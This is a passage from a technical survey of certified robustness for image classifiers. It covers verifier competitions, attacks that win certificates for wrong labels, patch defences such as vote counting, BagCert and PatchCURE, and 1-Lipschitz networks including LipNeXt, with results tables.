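α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 problems but lost first place because of its one penalty, the only one it received in the whole regular track. SuperSimple's PGD attack, which found 1,007 counterexamples across the regular track, found none here, so the hiding seems to have worked. The benchmark exposed few errors, and five of the seven verifiers had no penalties. But it covers only two simple networks, and a verifier could still have bugs that appear only with other layer types.

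Two other checks don't require planted counterexamples. ACT, another entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its own bounds, so a value outside those bounds reveals an error. The organisers' long-term goal is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate, much simpler program could check.

### A stable answer can be wrong

Even a valid certificate proves only that the answer is stable. A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture would be certified on every input against every attack. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10%, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers.

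An attacker can exploit the difference between stability and correctness. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, searched for changes to pictures that produced a wrong label and a strong certificate for it. The changes were larger than the certificate covers, but smooth and similar in all colours so that people would hardly notice them.

The bound-propagation test used CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP. The first column of results gives the share of natural images that the networks classified correctly and certified, and the second gives the share of attacked images that they misclassified and certified.

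| ε | Networks | Natural, correct and certified | Attacked, wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

These are averages over the networks in each group. In all four groups, attacked pictures got certificates for wrong labels more often than natural pictures got them for correct ones. The paper's text gives only about 15% for attacked pictures at ε = 2/255, which doesn't match its table.

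Results for randomized smoothing were more mixed. On CIFAR-10, attacked pictures had a larger average certified radius than natural ones at all four noise levels (0.65 versus 0.47 at σ = 0.5, for example). On ImageNet, the average radii were almost equal at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 the radius was 0.38 for attacked pictures and 0.61 for natural ones. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computation, which may have weakened the attack.

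These certificates are all correct. Suppose the original picture has a certified radius of 0.47 and the attacked one has 0.65. The two regions can't overlap, because the classifier gives each picture only one label, so the pictures must be at least 1.12 apart. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by only about 5 levels out of 255 covers that distance.

Vote counting has the same weakness. An attacker who controls 22 of the 32 columns of a CIFAR-10 picture can reach 25 bands of width 4. A wrong class could then win by 25 votes to 7, a margin of 18, which is enough for a certificate against a 5×5 patch. Changing this many columns would be easy to see, but a subtle change to the whole picture might have the same effect, since it can reach every band. Ghiasi and colleagues didn't test vote counting.

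Defenders of certificates can reply that these attacks break the threat model, and no proof covers an attacker who does that. The attacks also don't affect the published accuracy figures. But a certificate isn't evidence that a label is correct.

### Certificates for new pictures

Certified accuracy is measured on the test pictures, and a new picture has no certificate until the defender runs the check on it. With column voting, the check takes almost no extra computation, because the votes that determine the answer also give the margin. Bound propagation may take more than 1,000 seconds, far too long for a moving car, as it did for some pictures on the networks that Kaulen trained.

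A successful check rules out interference by an attacker who stayed within the limit, but it can't show that the answer is right, since nobody knows the true label of a new picture. The best available evidence is how often certified answers were right on test pictures. Certified accuracy doesn't measure this because it leaves out certified wrong answers. If 5,758 of 10,000 test pictures have correct certified answers and 300 have wrong certified answers, a certified answer is right about 95% of the time, provided new pictures resemble the test set and no one attacks them beyond the limit.

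New pictures often differ from the test set. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained on German traffic signs that classified 96.5% of German signs correctly. It classified only 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs correctly, even though the comparison included only sign types that also exist in the German set. Certified accuracy on the Chinese signs could therefore be at most 81.5%, however high it was on the German signs.

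## Certificates that combine structure with propagated bounds

The vote-counting rule follows from interval bound propagation (IBP) if the calculation starts at the votes instead of the pixels. Let s_{i,c} be 1 if band i votes for class c and 0 otherwise. Counting votes is then a linear layer, and the margin of the true class y over a rival k is a weighted sum, with weight +1 on every vote for y and −1 on every vote for k:

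m_k = Σ s_{i,y} − Σ s_{i,k}, summed over all bands i.

Now fix one patch position and let R be the set of bands the patch touches. The bands outside R contain the same pixels as before, so their votes keep their exact values. A band in R might vote in any way, so each of its votes gets the interval [0, 1]. By the interval rules, the lower bound takes 0 for each vote for y and 1 for each vote for k, so each band in R contributes 0 − 1 = −1:

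lower(m_k) = Σ (s_{i,y} − s_{i,k}) − |R|, summed over the bands outside R,

where |R| is the number of bands in R. This bound is positive exactly when the margin among the votes out of reach exceeds the number of votes within reach, which is the check by position. In the earlier vote of 22 to 8 with evenly spaced rival votes, the votes out of reach split 16 to 6 and the patch reaches 8 bands, so the bound is 16 − 6 − 8 = 2.

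Intervals lose no precision here because each vote enters the sum once and all the affected votes can take their worst values together. They usually do lose precision when several numbers depend on the same input. This happens with top-k certificates, where the older check assigns the same affected votes to several rivals at once, which CostCert does not do.

The global rule is a looser version of the same calculation. It starts from the clean margin and subtracts 2 for every affected band, as if each had voted for the true class. Metzen and Yatsura illustrate the difference with a patch that reaches 3 votes in an input where the true class leads by 5. The global rule requires a lead above 6, so it cannot certify this input. The true class leads by 1 among the 3 affected votes and therefore by 4 among the rest. The interval bound is 4 − 3 = 1, which is enough to certify the input.

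Their proof also covers other ways of combining votes, as long as an extra vote for a class never lowers that class's score. The defender sets every reachable vote to 0 for the true class and 1 for the rivals, then runs the combining step once for each patch position. IBP treats a ReLU the same way, by applying it to both ends of its input range.

A structural certificate is therefore a form of bound propagation. It assumes that every branch the attacker can reach could output any value in [0, 1], without analyzing the branch itself, and computes exactly from there on. This interval holds for any weights, so the defender knows it before training the network.

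### Tighter bounds on the affected votes

Metzen and Yatsura call these intervals "trivial" and suggest computing tighter ones with IBP as future work. For column voting, a defender could let the patch pixels range from 0 to 1, keep the band's other pixels fixed and propagate the ranges through the base classifier to get a range of scores for each class. If a class's whole range lies on one side of the voting threshold, the patch can't change that vote. Otherwise the vote keeps the interval [0, 1]. The combined method would never certify fewer images than plain counting, since in the worst case it uses the same intervals.

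Each vote for the true class that the defender can prove the patch cannot change raises the lower bound by 2, because that band then contributes +1 instead of −1. A 5×5 patch touches 8 bands of width 4, but it covers only one column of each of the two outermost bands, or 5 of each band's 128 visible pixels. If IBP could prove that those two votes cannot change, the patch could change only 6 votes, as a 3-pixel patch can now, and the margin that the global rule requires would drop from 16 to 12.

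Metzen and Yatsura attacked BagCert, their network with small receptive fields, and the results suggest that many votes counted as affected are safe. For each image, they picked the patch position and rival class with the smallest guaranteed margin, then adjusted the patch's pixels for 100 steps. The attack usually flipped votes near the middle of the region the patch could reach, but votes near the edge were much harder to flip. With 7×7 receptive fields, a 5×5 patch reaches up to 11×11 = 121 cells of the output grid, and 32 of those cells have at most four altered pixels among the 49 in their receptive fields. Treating all 32 votes as fixed would reduce the number of affected votes by about a quarter.

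The combined method would need far more computation, though. One CIFAR-10 image has 784 patch positions with 8 affected bands each, so at about two passes per interval calculation, it would need roughly 12,500 passes instead of 32. Ordinary training would probably also leave the ranges so wide that most of them straddle the threshold, and the method would then certify nothing extra. Interval training would narrow them, but the whole-picture CIFAR-10 network lost nearly half its clean accuracy when trained that way. A band classifier might lose less, because it would only have to resist a few altered pixels at its edge, but this is a guess. The defender would also have to repeat the calculation after every change to the weights and allow for rounding errors.

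### Training on the certificate

BagCert keeps the crude intervals and instead puts the certificate into the training loss. Levine and Feizi train their base classifier on single bands, so their training never uses the margin of the full vote. BagCert computes all its votes (1,024 on CIFAR-10) in one pass, which makes training directly on the margin practical.

A patch that reaches r cells can't change the answer if the margin is above 2r. Metzen and Yatsura treat every r from 0 to a limit R as equally likely instead of fixing r in advance. The share of these values that a picture withstands is its margin divided by 2R, capped at 1, and they train the network to raise that share. In their best CIFAR-10 setting, 2R is 512, half the number of cells, so R is 256, the number of cells a 10×10 patch reaches with 7×7 receptive fields. A picture with a margin of 300 votes is already safe against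 6×6 patches, which reach 144 cells, but training keeps pushing its margin up until it reaches 512.

Like IBP training, this is certified training because the loss comes from the bound. IBP training has to make the weights insensitive to the patch, but BagCert's design already limits the patch to affecting 121 votes, so training only has to get more cells to vote correctly. This helps explain why BagCert's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is much higher than the IBP network's.

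The training seems to have improved speed more than accuracy. When Metzen and Yatsura certified BagCert with the global rule, its trade-off between clean and certified accuracy was nearly the same as block voting's. They suspect that both methods are close to the best this rule allows. BagCert certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 43 seconds, while block voting took 788. On ImageNet, BagCert reached 22.9% certified accuracy with the check by position and 18.9% with the global rule.

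### Choosing how much of the network sees small regions

Small receptive fields limit what each feature can contribute, and the resulting loss of accuracy is clearer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. PatchCleanser avoids this loss but must run its network many times. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of defences that covers the range between these two approaches.

The defence starts from a vision transformer with 12 attention layers, which cuts a picture into a 14×14 grid of tiles. In the first k layers, each tile exchanges information only with the other tiles in its group, so a patch can alter only the groups it touches. A group can be two whole columns (14×2 tiles) or a small square (2×2 tiles). The defence then applies PatchCleanser's pairs of masks to the resulting features instead of the pixels. The remaining 12 − k layers mix all the tiles as usual.

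The early layers run once per picture and the later layers run once per mask. With k = 12, only an average and a linear layer run once per mask. These need about 500 times less computation than the rest of the network, so repeating them dozens of times adds almost nothing. With k = 0, the whole network runs for every mask, as in PatchCleanser.

The figures below are for ImageNet with a 32×32 patch anywhere on a 224×224 image. The last column gives inference speed on one workstation GPU, not certification speed.

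| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups, k = 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups, k = 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups, k = 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups, k = 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, 2×2 groups, k = 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
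| PatchCURE, 2×2 groups, k = 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

With 14×2 groups, moving from k = 12 to k = 0 makes the defence about ten times slower and adds less than 4 points to either accuracy. Group size matters more. A 32-pixel patch can touch two 14×2 groups, which cover 56 of the 196 tiles. With 2×2 groups it can touch only 16 tiles, so the masks can hide much less of the picture. However, 2×2 groups work well only if later layers combine them. Restoring all those layers raises certified accuracy from 46.8% to 61.6% and makes the defence 79 times slower.

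The fastest version is nearly as fast as the undefended network and certifies almost twice as many images as BagCert. Part of that gain comes from the vision transformer, since Xiang and colleagues' convolutional versions certify 35% to 44% of images. Larger patches hurt the fast 14×2 version more than the others because each extra group a patch touches exposes two more whole columns.

PatchCURE also propagates a bound, though a very crude one. Its proof maps the pixels the attacker controls to the features the attacker might control, then certifies against changes to those features. It treats each feature as either fixed or completely free, without calculating how far a free one can move. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining PatchCURE with certified training in future work.

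### Networks whose layers cannot stretch a change

The certificate of a 1-Lipschitz network depends on a limit on how far the output can move when the input moves, not on votes or small receptive fields. A function is L-Lipschitz if its outputs for any two inputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that a network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which this holds, is at most the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

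Multiplying these constants is a form of bound propagation that takes very little compute, since it carries only one number from layer to layer. For ordinary networks, the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024, even if no actual change grows nearly that much. A 1-Lipschitz network is trained with every layer's constant held at or below 1, so the product stays at or below 1 at any depth.

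The certified radius against ℓ2 attacks is then

radius = (F_y − F_k) / (√2 · L),

where F_y is the highest score and F_k the runner-up's. An attack of length r moves the list of scores by a distance of at most Lr. The margin falls fastest if the attack lowers F_y and raises F_k by equal amounts. Each then changes by Lr/√2, so the margin falls by √2 · Lr.

Suppose L = 1 and the top two scores are 2.1 and 1.4. The margin is 0.7 and the radius is 0.7/1.414 = 0.495. The certificate covers attacks of length 108/255 (about 0.42), a common test size, but not attacks of length 1, which would need a margin of 1.42. One pass through the network gives both the prediction and the radius.

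A network's margin does not show how robust it is unless its Lipschitz constant is also known. Brau and colleagues tracked the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image and found that it fell from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

The layer that maps x₁ and x₂ to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ shows why this bound can stay tight in deep networks. Dividing both outputs by √2 gives a layer that preserves every distance, and applying it twice returns the original inputs. IBP's ranges still widen by a factor of about 1.4 at each layer, but the Lipschitz bound stays exact for any number of layers. Matrices that preserve distances are called orthogonal, and most 1-Lipschitz networks use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights. A layer that shrinks distances would also be 1-Lipschitz, but it would tend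 to shrink the margin too.

Brau and colleagues sort the ways of imposing the constraint by where it enters training. A penalty in the loss can push the weights towards orthogonal matrices, but doesn't guarantee orthogonality. A formula can turn unrestricted numbers into valid weights, for example by dividing a matrix by its largest stretching factor. The optimizer can also move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. All three methods also need a loss that rewards a wide margin, because a valid certificate with a radius near zero is useless. One common loss penalises any margin below √2 · Lε, where ε is the target radius. Apart from a constant, BagCert's loss has the same form, with 2R in place of √2 · Lε.

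### Results up to two billion parameters

The largest 1-Lipschitz network in this literature, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), has about 2 billion parameters. It is trained with an optimizer that keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, which replaces a slow matrix calculation at each step with a few multiplications and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. The network uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which shifts the image, up to sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and leaves the mixing to the orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

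These are its best results against ℓ2 attacks, next to the strongest earlier 1-Lipschitz network in the comparison.

| Test set and attack size | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 87.2% | 54.5% |
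| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet results for LipNeXt come from separately trained models, one for each attack size. All the CIFAR-10 networks in the table were trained with extra images from a generative model, as was BRONet on ImageNet, but LipNeXt's ImageNet models were not. At 36/255 on ImageNet, LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, and its certified accuracy is only half a point higher, though it is 3.6 points higher than that of a BRONet trained without the extra images.

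Making the network larger still helps. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making it four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth stopped helping at around 64 layers.

These radii are small. Randomized smoothing certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 in 2019, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at 0.14. However, LipNeXt's guarantee is deterministic and takes one forward pass to compute instead of thousands.

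The constraint also rules out the transformer's usual attention, whose output can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The guarantee requires L to be at least the network's true Lipschitz constant. A common method for estimating how much a matrix can stretch its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt's weights are also only approximately orthogonal between corrections. If each of 32 layers had a constant of 1.001, the network's constant could be about 1.03, and radii computed with L = 1 would be about 3% too large. Rounding can also invalidate certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026)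 reports counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program that calculates exactly, which arise because the network itself runs in rounded arithmetic.

### A difference of degree

Vote counting is a Lipschitz certificate if the distance between two pictures is the number of 5×5 patches needed to turn one into the other. With bands 4 pixels wide, one patch changes each class's count by at most 8, so L = 8. Brau and colleagues' general theorem has a factor of 2 instead of √2 when L limits each score separately, so the radius is the margin divided by 2 × 8. A margin of 20 gives 1.25 patches, so the certificate covers one patch. For the 250 networks trained on separate parts of the data, L = 1 and a margin of 109 gives a radius of 54.5, which matches the 54 poisoned examples found earlier.

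Randomized smoothing fits the same pattern. Brau and colleagues derive Cohen and colleagues' certified radius from the fact that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier.

The methods therefore differ mainly in how much they use the weights to get bounds. Vote counting doesn't use them. In a 1-Lipschitz network, every weight matrix must satisfy one condition, and the same bound then holds for every picture. IBP and CROWN use the actual weights and recompute the bounds for each picture.

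Vote counting fails against ℓ∞ attacks because it assigns the interval [0, 1] to the vote of every band an attack reaches, and these attacks reach all of them. If IBP showed that 30 of the 32 bands keep their votes under such an attack, the same sum would have only two free votes and could certify the picture.

The two kinds of certificate therefore differ mathematically in degree, but the distinction still matters in practice because few methods fall between them. BagCert and PatchCURE assume the attacker completely controls every affected vote or feature, while 1-Lipschitz networks don't use information about which parts of the image changed. A design midway between the two kinds would bound the affected branches from their weights and count the rest exactly. Metzen and Yatsura proposed this in a footnote but didn't test it.
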